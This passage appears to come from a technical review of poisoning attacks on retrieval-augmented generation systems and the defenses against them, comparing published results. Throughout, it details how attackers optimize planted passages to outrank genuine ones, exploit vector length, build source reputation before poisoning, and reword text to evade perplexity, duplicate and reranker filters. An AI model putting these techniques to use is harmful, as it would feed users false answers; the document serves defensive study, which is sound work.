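A β close to 1 makes reliability change slowly. Wang and colleagues tested the system with malicious sources in the minority. They used PoisonedRAG and an attack of their own, Adaptive Tampering, in which a language model makes varied changes to genuine documents. With DeepSeek-V3 as the answering model, attack success changed as follows:

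| Questions | Attack | Several sources, no defense | SecureCollaRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical notes | PoisonedRAG | 78.8% | 5.2% |
| Medical notes | Adaptive Tampering | 32.1% | 5.7% |
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 72.9% | 16.1% |
| Natural Questions | Adaptive Tampering | 65.0% | 27.1% |

These figures count every answer that a judging model marked wrong, so they include ordinary mistakes. Wang and colleagues report no accuracy without an attack, so it is unknown whether the defense lowers answer quality, or by how much. The network was also trained on documents made with Adaptive Tampering, so it had already seen that kind of attack. With Qwen 2.5 14B on the medical notes, a simpler filter based on keyword density did better against PoisonedRAG, with 14.3% of answers marked wrong compared with 23.8% for the network.

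The reliability scores separated the sources well under PoisonedRAG, averaging 0.885 for honest sources and 0.018 for malicious ones on the medical notes. Under Adaptive Tampering, the malicious average rose to 0.287. Documents that fool the network also raise their source's reliability score, which can help that source's later documents pass.

Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a document. Their proof assumes that poisoned and clean documents form separate clusters, but their plots show Adaptive Tampering documents mixed in with clean ones.

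### Where trust weights fail

In a Sybil attack, an attacker creates many sources to get many votes. In the mountain example, 17 blogs with a reliability of 60% would outweigh the agency and the encyclopedia together. Under log-odds weighting, new sources that started at 50% reliability would have no weight until they had built a record. None of the three systems that track source reliability has passed a test against coordinated false identities. RA-RAG's adversaries acted independently, Wang and colleagues assume that malicious sources do the same, and Kumar and Sahaym leave the problem to whatever service verifies identities.

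A patient attacker can build that record with clean documents and then start adding poisoned ones. In Kumar and Sahaym's simulation, reviewers had to catch 19 poisoned documents from a source with a long clean history before the system trusted it no more than an unknown source. This assumed that about 34% of documents were poisoned at the start. With a starting rate of 5%, reviewers had to catch only three. Poisoned documents that nobody catches don't count toward either total. An attacker who hacks a trusted source's account doesn't need to build a record, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that RA-RAG would keep trusting a hacked account until its next periodic update.

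Copying between sources can mislead a vote even without an attacker. The log-odds formula assumes that sources make mistakes independently, so if three blogs repeat one mistaken press release, the system counts one error three times. RA-RAG's artificial sources were built independently, so its experiments don't show how much copying would matter. Merging copies into one vote would help, but only where the operator can detect them.

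Estimates based on agreement also penalize a source that is right before the others are. If a survey changed a mountain's official height, the first site to publish the new figure would be outvoted, and RA-RAG would lower its estimated reliability for being correct. This may have happened to a mild degree with the breaking-news account, whose estimated reliability was too low. Hwang and colleagues note that few other sources covered its recent posts.

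Using checked answers avoids the dependence on agreement, but an attacker may be able to corrupt the checks. Kumar and Sahaym's system cannot distinguish an honest source with 12% of its reviews falsified from a source that really poisons 12% of its documents. At the 34% starting rate, either source loses its advantage over an unknown source once the share passes 11.5%. At the 5% rate, the limit is 1.3%. If both kinds of evidence faded equally fast, the limits would rise to the starting rates, 34% and 5%. An attacker would then need to falsify more reviews to discredit an honest source, but a dishonest source could also poison more of its documents without losing its advantage.

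## Making the retriever harder to fool

To affect the answer, a poisoned passage that entered the corpus under a respectable source must still be among the k passages the retriever returns. The simple form of PoisonedRAG achieves this for one question by copying the question into the passage. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can optimize a single passage to match many questions.

### How one passage can match many queries

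Two questions about mountains might have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.6. A planted passage whose vector points midway between them has a similarity of 0.89 to each. If the best genuine passage for each question scores 0.8, the planted passage ranks first for both questions.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, extend the idea to any number of questions. The attacker collects a sample Q of questions on a subject, averages their vectors, and looks for a passage p whose vector E(p) has the largest dot product with that average:

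maximize ((1/|Q|) Σ E(q)) · E(p)

The attacker doesn't need to see the rest of the corpus.

Retrievers that rank by dot product score a passage on its vector's length as well as its direction, while cosine similarity ignores length. In the example, a passage whose vector points midway between the two questions and has a length of 3 would score 2.68 for both, while a genuine passage of length 1 could never score more than 1. Ben-Tov and Sharif found dot-product retrievers more vulnerable, and the passages they planted had unusually long vectors.

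Retrievers also differ in how widely they spread their text vectors. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine similarity close to zero, but some retrievers place their vectors so close together that even unrelated texts score as similar, a property called anisotropy. A passage near the center of these vectors is close to many queries at once. Of two public retrievers that use cosine similarity, E5 is more anisotropic than MiniLM and was consistently easier to attack. This is a correlation, and nobody has yet shown that spreading the vectors out would make a given retriever safer.

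### From HotFlip to GASLITE

The standard way to find a passage that fools a retriever is gradient-based token replacement. The gradient estimates how the similarity score would change if the attacker swapped one token for another, so the attacker can pick promising swaps without trying every token in the vocabulary. Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced this technique, HotFlip, in 2018 to make text classifiers fail. Zhong and colleagues applied it to retrieval in 2023 and showed that retrievers could return a few planted passages even for questions the attacker had never seen.

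GASLITE, Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, changes several tokens at each step and checks that the retriever will split the resulting text back into the same tokens. Zhong and colleagues' method often lost much of its effect because the retriever split its text into different tokens. GASLITE appends its optimized tokens to whatever message the attacker wants to spread.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine retrievers on MS-MARCO's 8.8 million passages. A single passage aimed at one known question ranked first every time on all nine. Filling the same space with the question itself reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of questions, depending on the retriever. They then aimed ten passages at a subject, such as Harry Potter, and tested questions they had held back. On six of the nine retrievers, at least one planted passage reached the top ten for more than half of these questions. Unrelated questions were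 much harder to cover. With 100 passages, the attack reached the top ten for 5% to 20% of them on most retrievers.

Contriever was an extreme case, since a single passage reached the top ten for every held-out question on a subject. Many earlier poisoning studies used Contriever, so their success rates may overstate the danger to systems with other retrievers. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) also found large differences among retrievers built on large language models.

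Choosing a less vulnerable retriever gives only limited protection. Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted the ten Harry Potter passages they had made for MiniLM into the text of the seven novels, then loaded the novels into OpenWebUI, a popular chat application that uses MiniLM by default. OpenWebUI split the text in its own way, but a planted passage still reached the model for 13 of 20 questions, and seven answers became negative about Harry Potter. The same hostile message without the optimized words reached the model once and changed no answers.

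Keeping the retriever's parameters secret isn't reliable protection either. *TROPT* (2026), a framework for such attacks, includes a version that works through a commercial embedding model's public interface.

### Averaging fragments with RAGPart

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, propose two defenses that change how the retriever scores a document. RAGPart relies on the fact that a fragment of an honest document usually has a vector close to that of the whole. Some retrievers learn this directly, because their training treats a random excerpt and its document as a matching pair. Optimized text usually sits in one part of a document whose other parts have little to do with the query. RAGPart works as follows:

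1. Split every document into five fragments and compute a vector for each.
2. Form every possible group of three fragments, which gives ten groups, and average the vectors in each.
3. Build ten indexes, one for each group, and search them all.
4. Return the documents that appear in the most result lists.

Suppose each fragment of a genuine document scores 0.7 for a query, while a poisoned document has one fragment that scores 0.95 and four that score 0.2. With dot products, the score of an averaged vector is the average of the scores, so a group of three that includes the poisoned fragment scores (0.95 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.45 and ranks below the genuine document's groups, which score 0.7.

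The order of the steps matters. If the system joined each group's three fragments as text and then computed one vector, the optimized words could still dominate the vectors of the six groups, out of ten, that contain them. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested this simpler version with the same vote, and it stopped far fewer attacks.

The proofs behind similar voting defenses don't apply to RAGPart. Those defenses make a single decision, so an attacker who controls a minority of the votes can't change it. A retriever has to return several documents, so a poisoned document that appears in only four of ten lists still gets in if the lowest-ranked clean document that would otherwise be returned appears in three. Returning only one document would restore the guarantee but make retrieval much worse.

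Pathmanathan and colleagues derive a condition under which clean documents win the vote. It assumes that a group is harmful only if it contains at least two poisoned fragments. With two poisoned fragments out of five, three of the ten groups contain both, and the defense holds. With three, seven groups contain at least two, and it fails. The assumption is unproven, so RAGPart is an empirical defense rather than a certified ranking method. An attacker could break the assumption by making one fragment's vector long enough. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider such vectors hard to make and easy to detect. GASLITE routinely made them on dot-product retrievers, although a filter that rejected unusually long vectors caught the basic version of the attack. A version designed to evade that filter still reached the top ten for 9.6% of questions.

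### Masking suspicious words with RAGMask

RAGMask looks for the words that got a document retrieved. It first fetches more documents than the system needs. It then masks one short stretch of tokens at a time and recomputes the document's similarity to the query. If the similarity drops by more than a threshold δ, RAGMask keeps that stretch masked. It then reranks the documents by their remaining text. If an attacker pasted "What is the name of the highest mountain?" into a document about kitchen appliances, masking the question would sharply reduce the document's similarity to that query, and the document would fall out of the results.

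Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defenses on Natural Questions, which has 2.7 million documents, and FiQA, a financial question set with about 58,000 documents. They made irrelevant documents retrievable in four ways. Two used HotFlip, with the new tokens either kept together or scattered through the text, and a third pasted the query into the document. The fourth, AdvRAGgen, trains a language model to paraphrase the document so that it matches the query without copying the query's wording. For Natural Questions, the table shows how often the retriever returned at least one relevant document without an attack, and how often it returned at least one poisoned document under AdvRAGgen.

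| Retriever | Relevant, no defense | Relevant, RAGPart | Relevant, RAGMask | Poisoned, no defense | Poisoned, RAGPart | Poisoned, RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% | 91% | 6% | 8% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% | 79% | 3% | 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% | 70% | 5% | 7% |

Both defenses held up about as well against the other three attacks. HotFlip did poorly against the two stronger retrievers at first, when Pathmanathan and colleagues limited it to 30 rounds. With 100 rounds, it succeeded 90% of the time against an undefended Multilingual E5, but the defenses still kept its success rate to 2% or less.

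Pathmanathan and colleagues' results show a sizable loss of retrieval quality, though they describe it as small. On average, the share of questions for which the retriever found a relevant document fell by 25 percentage points with RAGPart and 13 with RAGMask. A genuine passage on Everest matches the query largely because of words such as "highest mountain," which RAGMask can't distinguish from planted ones.

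The RAGMask columns also use different settings, with masks of one token for the relevant documents and ten for the poisoned ones. A separate test on FiQA used the same settings for both. With no defense, the retriever found relevant documents for 74% of queries and poisoned ones for 95%. With δ = 0.01 and ten-token masks, these fell to 66% and 7%. Raising δ to 0.1 avoided any loss of relevant documents, but the retriever still found poisoned ones for 49% of queries. The best compromise was δ = 0.05 with 25-token masks, at 71% and 9%. A threshold of δ = 0.5 should leave almost all text unmasked, yet it still cut the share of queries that retrieved poisoned documents to 57%, so something other than masking may explain part of the improvement.

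Neither defense calls the answering model. RAGPart does most of its computation when it builds the index, but it has to store and search ten vectors per document. RAGMask runs the retriever's encoder again for every masked stretch of every candidate while the user waits.

Every poisoned document in these tests was irrelevant before the attacker altered it. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their defenses may fail against a false document that is already on topic, such as one that puts Mount Everest in Spain. They may also fail against the passage on Mount Fuji, because if RAGMask removed the copied question, two or three sentences about the world's highest mountain would remain. False texts like these often succeeded in the PoisonedRAG experiments even without the copied question.

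### Testing the words that matter most with GMTP

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, also mask words, but they check whether the words fit the surrounding text. Their method examines each document after retrieval:

1. Use the gradient to find up to ten tokens that have the most influence on the similarity score.
2. Mask each of these tokens in turn and have BERT, a small language model trained to fill in blanks, estimate the probability of the original token.
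3. Average the five lowest probabilities.
4. Discard the document if the average is below a threshold, set at a tenth of the typical value for known relevant documents.

On Natural Questions, the average was about 29% for relevant documents and 0.02% for poisoned ones. The system replaces each discarded document with the next best match.

Kim and colleagues tested three attacks with Llama 2 7B as the answering model, 200 questions from each dataset and k = 10. The first was the version of PoisonedRAG that optimizes text against the retriever. The second, Phantom, is a trigger-word attack by Chaudhari and colleagues, and it made the model refuse questions containing "iPhone." The third, AdvDecoding, had the same aim as Phantom but used a language model to make its text more fluent. The table shows attack success without and with GMTP.

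| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 80.0% → 3.5% | 89.5% → 7.5% | 72.5% → 4.5% |
| Phantom | 24.0% → 0.5% | 60.0% → 0.0% | 38.5% → 0.0% |
| AdvDecoding | 13.0% → 0.5% | 20.5% → 0.0% | 9.5% → 0.0% |

GMTP's miss rate was at most 0.1%, so the few remaining attack successes are probably ordinary wrong answers. Clean accuracy fell by at most six points. Retrieval quality fell more on MS-MARCO, where a score for ranking relevant documents near the top dropped from 0.171 to 0.114 in the trigger-word tests.

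These results are better than RAGPart's or RAGMask's, with less loss of quality, but they apply to text that an attacker optimized against the retriever. Kim and colleagues did not test naturally written falsehoods and expect GMTP to struggle with them. A copied question followed by fluent sentences on Mount Fuji contains few improbable words. Kim and colleagues also did not test an adaptive attack that keeps BERT's probabilities high. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried a similar attack against a filter for unnatural text. They favored fluent words while optimizing and kept most of their attack's success.

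*ProGRank* (2026) proposes another defense, which reranks passages using only signals from the retriever. The paper also cites benchmarks in which adaptive poisoning weakened many existing defenses.

### Training on poisoned examples

A developer can instead train the retriever to rank false passages lower. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, had a language model rewrite genuine passages with invented facts, contradictions or faulty reasoning. They then trained a small retriever on sets of three texts, each consisting of a question q, the genuine passage d⁺ and its false version d⁻. Training reduces the loss

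L = max(0, s(q, d⁻) − s(q, d⁺) + 0.2)

where s is cosine similarity. If the Everest passage scores 0.80 and the Fuji version 0.78, the loss is 0.18, and it reaches zero only when Everest leads by 0.2.

This is the only defense in this section that targets fluent falsehoods, but the evidence for it is weak. When Kumar and colleagues poisoned 10% of the Natural Questions examples, training the retriever reduced the attack success rate from 10.1% to 7.2%. When they poisoned 5%, attacks succeeded more often against the trained retriever (9.1%) than against the ordinary one (6.1%). On a set of medical questions, training made little difference. Each condition had a single run and only 33 to 190 questions open to attack, so the improvement at 10% amounts to at most six questions.

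It is also unclear what the retriever could learn that would help with new questions. It might memorize that Everest is the answer to this one, or pick up the style of the model that wrote the false versions. Neither would help with a false claim on another subject by a different writer. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that the training carries over to new subjects, and rely on a second defense at the answering stage.

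### Adding keyword search

Many systems combine dense retrieval with BM25, a keyword method that scores a passage by how often the query's words appear in it, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for the passage's length. Optimizing a passage's vector doesn't directly raise its BM25 score, so a hybrid system might seem harder to fool.

In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate with BM25 was zero when they poisoned 5% to 20% of the examples and 1.1% when they poisoned 30%. They warn against treating this as a defense. BM25 put the genuine passage in its top five for only 7% of questions, compared with 26% for the dense retriever. The poisoned passages were rewrites that kept most of the original keywords, so BM25 probably missed many of them for the same reason it missed the originals.

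Attackers can also include the query's words, as the simple form of PoisonedRAG does. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested passages that begin with the target question. Attack success on Natural Questions was 72.2% with Contriever and 48.6% with BM25, compared with 72.8% and 67.6% on HotpotQA.

A hybrid system's resistance to attack also depends on how it merges the two rankings. If it accepts the top passages from either list, an attacker's passage has to rank high in only one. If it requires a passage to rank high in both, it excludes nonsense text that would rank high only in the dense retriever's list, but it also loses genuine passages that use different words from the query. Neither study tested a hybrid system. A passage that opens with the question and continues in fluent sentences would probably rank high in both lists.

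### Adding a reranker

A dense retriever computes a passage's vector before it receives the query. A reranker processes the query and passage together, so it can detect when a question in the passage doesn't fit the text around it. Reranking takes longer, so systems apply it only to a shortlist of passages.

Yang and colleagues retrieved 100 candidates per question and used a reranker to choose five. They trained two small rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA, on clean data only. They also appended the user's question to every candidate before reranking, so that a poisoned passage gained no advantage from already containing the question. The table shows attack success on Natural Questions with five planted passages per question and Llama 3 8B as the answering model.

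| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG, written by a language model | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| PoisonedRAG, copied question | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| False text alone | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| P²A | 91.8% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| P³A | 82.2% | 72.2% | 71.0% |

Reranking greatly weakened the older attacks and raised clean accuracy from 33.4% to between 37.4% and 41.4%, so developers have good reason to use it even apart from security. Reranking did much less against plain false text, lowering its success rate from 37.0% to about 30%. A reranker scores passages by how well they answer the question, so a well-written false passage can still rank highly.

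Yang and colleagues' two attacks, P²A and P³A, exploit the fact that rerankers score direct, encyclopedic writing highly. In P²A, a language model writes the false passage in that style, and the attacker needs no access to the system. P³A then changes about 1% of the characters to raise the reranker's score further. This step requires the reranker's parameters, but passages optimized against one of the two rerankers also worked on the other. P³A succeeded on 58.6% of questions with a single planted passage.

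A longer shortlist helps a little, because more genuine passages compete for the five places. Increasing it from 40 candidates to 100 reduced P²A's success rate from 76.4% to 63.0%. Rewording the user's question before retrieval, another easy measure, lowered P³A's success rate from 72.2% to 63.8%.

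## Filtering the retrieved passages

After the retriever and any reranker have chosen the passages, a filter can remove some before the model answers. It can use evidence that a retriever doesn't have, such as how the passages compare with each other or how the model uses them. Published results are often very good. *GuardRAG* (2026), one of the newest filters, reports removing at least 95% of poisoned passages on average and at most 10% of clean ones. But every filter relies on some trait that poisoned passages tend to have, so an attacker who can write a poisoned passage without that trait gets past it.

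### Perplexity thresholds

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text from left to right and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The average surprise is

f(R) = −(1/|R|) Σ log p(rᵢ | r₀ … rᵢ₋₁)

where |R| is the number of words in passage R, and the perplexity is e raised to that number. A perplexity of 100 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. *CPA-RAG* (2025), which presents a poisoning attack, tests it against a filter that removes every passage with a perplexity above 100 according to GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

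A perplexity filter needs no access to the answering model, and it can catch text that an attacker optimized into nonsense. It should fail against the simple form of PoisonedRAG, whose false text is fluent because a language model wrote it. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, tested a perplexity filter on Natural Questions. It missed 41% of PoisonedRAG's passages and removed 70% of the clean ones. Measuring perplexity over shorter windows of text lowered these rates to 29% and 20%. When Kumar and Sahaym set the threshold to remove only about 1% of clean passages, the filter missed every PoisonedRAG passage.

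### Comparing the halves of a passage

Cheng and colleagues propose a better filter called RAGuard. Two other works have the same name. One is a benchmark of misleading passages, and the other is the defense by Kumar and colleagues that trains the retriever on false passages. Cheng and colleagues' RAGuard needs no training and works as follows:

1. Retrieve 3k passages instead of k (15 when k is 5), to bring in more clean text.
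2. Split each passage in two and compute the average surprise of each half.
3. Remove the passage if the two halves differ unusually in surprise, if the higher of the two values is unusually high, or if the passage is unusually similar to the query.
4. Give the model the k highest-ranked passages that remain.

The filter compares the two halves of a passage because a copied question or a string of optimized words at the start often reads differently from the fluent text after it. A passage counts as unusual on a test if it falls in the top or bottom 2.5% of 1,000 passages drawn at random from the corpus, counting only the ends that the test checks. The experiments can't have used exactly this rule for similarity to the query, because the 15 closest passages out of 2.7 million would nearly all be more similar to the query than 97.5% of random passages, and the filter would remove them. When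 Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt the filter, they took the thresholds from clean passages that the retriever had returned.

Cheng and colleagues report that RAGuard's miss rate against PoisonedRAG was 3.8% on Natural Questions, 7.6% on MS-MARCO and 5.9% on HotpotQA, with false-positive rates of 2.8%, 3.9% and 9.9%. Some of their other figures are hard to reconcile with these. RAGuard removes a passage that fails any one test, so dropping a test cannot make it remove more passages. Yet the false-positive rate on Natural Questions rose to 40.0% when they dropped the test for the higher half. They also derive a minimum accuracy for the protected system, but with k = 5 their formula never guarantees more than about 3%.

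RAGuard should miss a passage that is fluent throughout and doesn't copy the question. Cheng and colleagues tested it against two attacks of roughly this kind. GPT-4 wrote new passages for one, and people rewrote poisoned text for the other. The miss rate stayed below 8%, and it isn't clear which of the three tests caught these passages. Kumar and Sahaym found that their version of the filter missed most PoisonedRAG passages once they deleted the copied question.

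*InceptionRAG* (2026) describes a related filter, FilterRAG, which removes passages where an unusually high share of the words come from the query. Either filter could also remove legitimate FAQ pages, since they repeat the questions their readers ask.

### Ten passages with three near-copies

Zou and colleagues produced each question's five poisoned passages by repeatedly giving a language model the same request, so the passages resemble each other. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.976 among poisoned passages on MS-MARCO, compared with 0.309 among clean ones.

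*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looks for this resemblance in the first stage of its defense. (In the second stage, the model compares the remaining passages with its parametric knowledge.) It uses k-means clustering to divide the passages' vectors into two groups so that each vector is close to its group's average. The filter then checks whether a group is suspiciously uniform, using cosine similarity to compare meaning and ROUGE-L to compare wording. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. "Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in the world" and "Mount Fuji is the tallest mountain on the planet" share six of their nine words in order, which gives a score of 0.67. Kumar and Sahaym list the fixed thresholds as 0.88 for cosine similarity and 0.25 for ROUGE-L. The first stage therefore needs an encoder but no calibration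 data and no access to the answering model.

Suppose the retriever returns ten passages about the highest mountain. Seven are separately written passages on Everest, with an average cosine similarity of 0.70 and little shared wording. The other three are near-copies of one text on Fuji, with a similarity of 0.95 and a ROUGE-L score of 0.7. K-means puts the copies in their own group. Both of their scores are above the thresholds, so the filter removes all three and passes only the Everest passages to the model.

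Now suppose the question is about a mountain's official height. A news agency reports that a new survey has changed the figure, and three newspapers print the report with small edits. The other seven passages are older pages with the old height. If the similarities are the same as before, the filter removes the three correct reports and the model gives the outdated height. The filter cannot distinguish three newspapers that printed one honest report from an attacker who posted one lie three times. An attacker could also get a genuine article removed by republishing it in several places.

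A duplicate filter that keeps one passage from each set of near-copies would keep the news report, but in the mountain example it would also keep one passage on Fuji. *CPA-RAG* tests such a filter with a similarity threshold of 0.8.

With GPT-4o as the answering model, TrustRAG's first stage reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 92% to 5% on HotpotQA, from 80% to 6% on Natural Questions and from 66% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Clean accuracy fell by six points on HotpotQA and four on MS-MARCO, and did not change on Natural Questions. But the first stage gave no protection against injected instructions, which succeeded 37% of the time on HotpotQA with or without it, probably because a lone planted passage has no near-copy that would reveal it. Zhou and colleagues leave such passages to the second stage.

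The small loss of accuracy may hide a larger loss of clean passages. Cheng and colleagues compared TrustRAG with their own filter and found that, when there was no attack, TrustRAG removed 21% of clean passages on Natural Questions and 47% on MS-MARCO. This does little harm if the remaining passages contain the same answer, but it could matter a lot in a small company corpus where only one document contains the answer.

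### Estimating how many passages to remove

Kim, Lee and Koo built RAGDefender, which also looks for near-copies but first estimates how many passages are poisoned. For questions that one passage can answer, it works as follows:

1. Divide the passages into two clusters by similarity.
2. Find the five most prominent words in the retrieved set, and count the passages that contain at least three of them. Prominence is measured by TF-IDF, which rewards frequent words but discounts those that appear in many passages.
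3. If no more than half of the passages qualify, take the size of the smaller cluster as the number of poisoned passages, N. Otherwise, take the size of the larger cluster.
4. List the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, add up the squared similarities of the pairs each passage belongs to, and remove the N passages with the highest totals.

In the mountain example, suppose the most prominent words come from the text on Fuji. Only three passages contain them, so N is 3. The three near-copies form the three most similar pairs, so each copy scores 2 × 0.95² = 1.8. All other passages score zero, and the filter removes the copies.

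But the seven passages on Everest also share words, such as "Everest" and "Nepal." If these are the most prominent, seven passages qualify and N becomes 7. The list of similar pairs now has 21 entries, three for Fuji and 18 for Everest. Each Everest passage belongs to about five pairs with a similarity of 0.7, which gives it a total of about 2.5, compared with 1.8 for each Fuji passage. The filter therefore removes all seven Everest passages and leaves the model with only the false passages on Fuji.

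Kim, Lee and Koo's main experiments on single-passage questions were unlikely to reveal this problem. Each question came with one relevant clean passage and a few loosely related ones, so the clean passages shared little vocabulary. RAGDefender needs no extra model calls, training or graphics processor. On Natural Questions, with 20 poisoned passages to five clean ones, it reduced attack success against Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89% to 2%. It did much worse inside BlendedRAG, a system that combines keyword and dense search. With six poisoned passages for every clean one, average attack success fell only from 90% to 62%.

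The smaller cluster always contains at least one passage, so this version of RAGDefender removes at least one even when there has been no attack. In testing, this lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by only 2% for Gemini and did not measurably lower it for the other models.

Filters that look for near-copies will probably fail against an attacker who plants one passage, or several that argue for the same falsehood in different ways. A single planted passage still succeeded on 20% of HotpotQA questions with Vicuna 7B. Kim, Lee and Koo also tested an attacker who made the poisoned passages less similar to each other. The defense reduced attack success on MS-MARCO from 97% to 15%, so the passages probably still resembled each other to some extent.

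### Attention concentrated on one passage

A lone poisoned passage may still stand out in the model's attention. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) reason in *Through the Stealth Lens* that if one passage in ten determines the answer, the model must have drawn on it much more than on the others. Their Attention-Variance Filter (AV Filter) has the model answer the question, then adds up the attention from the answer's words to each passage's words, averaged over all layers and attention heads. It converts the totals into percentages, so ten equally influential passages would get 10% each.

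The filter then computes the variance of these percentages. If the variance is above 26.2, the filter removes the passage with the highest share and repeats the calculation. When nine of the ten passages have equal shares, the variance exceeds the threshold once the remaining passage receives slightly more than 25% of the attention. Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold at one standard deviation above the average variance for clean passages.

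The operator also has to say in advance what share of the passages could be poisoned, because the filter stops once it has removed that share. In the main tests, the share was set to one in ten, so the filter could remove only one of the three passages on Fuji.

The results below are for RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, with one PoisonedRAG passage among ten. Each cell gives the figure without the filter, then with it.

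| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 72.0% → 64.0% | 50.0% → 56.8% | 23.4% → 8.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.0% → 56.0% | 57.4% → 56.8% | 17.2% → 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0% → 67.0% | 21.0% → 57.4% | 29.4% → 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 56.0% → 57.0% | 46.3% → 53.0% | 17.0% → 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% → 63.0% | 55.6% → 61.4% | 26.6% → 9.2% |

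OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to GPT-4o's attention, so Choudhary and colleagues used Mistral 7B to filter the passages before giving them to GPT-4o. A developer can use the filter with a closed model, but has to run an open model alongside it.

The poisoned passages in this test stated the false claim twice and were about twice as long as the clean ones, which could have raised their share of attention. Choudhary and colleagues also tried counting only the five words in each passage that received the most attention, which removes the effect of length. Attack success was then 7.4% for Mistral, similar to before. For the DeepSeek model it was 20.3%, higher than with no filter.

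The AV Filter should fail when most of the retrieved passages are poisoned, because the attention is then spread among them. It may also remove an honest passage if that passage is the only one containing the answer, because the model will draw heavily on it. Choudhary and colleagues therefore assume that at least two honest passages support the correct answer.

They also built an adaptive attack, which rewrites a poisoned passage to keep the false answer likely while lowering the variance. In tests of 20 questions per dataset, it succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most. The attacker needs to know the other retrieved passages exactly, and the optimization takes up to 10,000 seconds per question.

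### Activations while answering

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) detects poisoned answers using activations, the numbers that a model computes in each layer as it processes text. It records them at the last word of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, and uses them to label the answer as poisoned or correct. It doesn't remove any passages, and the operator decides what to do next.

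To build the detector, Tan and colleagues attacked their own RAG system. They collected the model's activations when it gave the attacker's answer and when it answered correctly using accurate passages. They then trained a small neural network to place examples of the same kind close together and different kinds far apart. The detector gives each new answer the label of the closest of 100 stored examples. The method therefore needs access to the model's internals and a supply of labeled attacks.

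Across three datasets and five models, RevPRAG detected between 97.0% and 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 7.0% of correct ones. On HotpotQA, it did about as well when one of the five retrieved passages was poisoned as when all five were, so it doesn't depend on there being near-copies among the passages. The check itself took about two milliseconds per answer.

These tests don't establish what the detector has learned to recognize. The examples contrast false answers from planted text with correct answers from accurate text, so the network may only be detecting a conflict between the passages and the model's parametric knowledge. If so, it would also flag an accurate report of a recent change, and it would miss a false claim about a subject which that knowledge doesn't cover. Tan and colleagues suggest retraining the detector as new attacks appear. They also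 acknowledge that publishing the code may help attackers evade it.

### Three layers in TRIS

Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine several signals so that a poisoned passage has to pass more than one test. Their system starts with 50 retrieved passages and has three layers:

- **Layer 1** computes new vectors with a different encoder from the retriever's, divides the passages into three clusters and keeps only the largest. If there is no clear majority, it keeps everything.
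- **Layer 2** compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and discards the passage if the overlap in words or short phrases exceeds 0.8.
- **Layer 3** has a language model answer the question from memory, then check each passage's claim against that answer. It discards only clear contradictions that show no sign of being a genuine update. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

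In the recommended setup, layer 3 runs only when the other two layers disagree. TRIS doesn't require training data or access to model weights, but layer 3 requires a model with some knowledge of the subject.

Munir and colleagues tested 100 questions per dataset, with five PoisonedRAG passages for each question and GPT-3.5 as the answering model. Layers 1 and 2 alone reduced attack success from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Accuracy under attack rose to 74%, 58% and 76%, compared with 76%, 74% and 82% without an attack. The gap was largest on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages.

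Testing the layers separately on Natural Questions showed where the improvement came from. The table covers both the simple and optimized forms of PoisonedRAG.

| Layers in use | Success, question at the start | Success, optimized text | Added time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% | none |
| 1 | 33% | 57% | 13 ms |
| 2 | 4% | about 71% | 8 ms |
| 3 | 68% | about 71% | 2.9 s |
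| 1 and 2 | 3% | 53% | 12 ms |
| 1 and 3 | 11% | 28% | 2.3 s |
| All three | 9% | 28% | 15.2 s |

Almost all the protection against the simple attack came from layer 2, which checks whether a passage begins with the question. An attacker can avoid that check by rewording the question. Munir and colleagues tried this, and nearly all the reworded passages still reached the top 50. Attack success against layers 1 and 2 rose from 3% to 32% on Natural Questions and reached 44% on HotpotQA. Running layer 3 on every query reduced the 32% to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per query.

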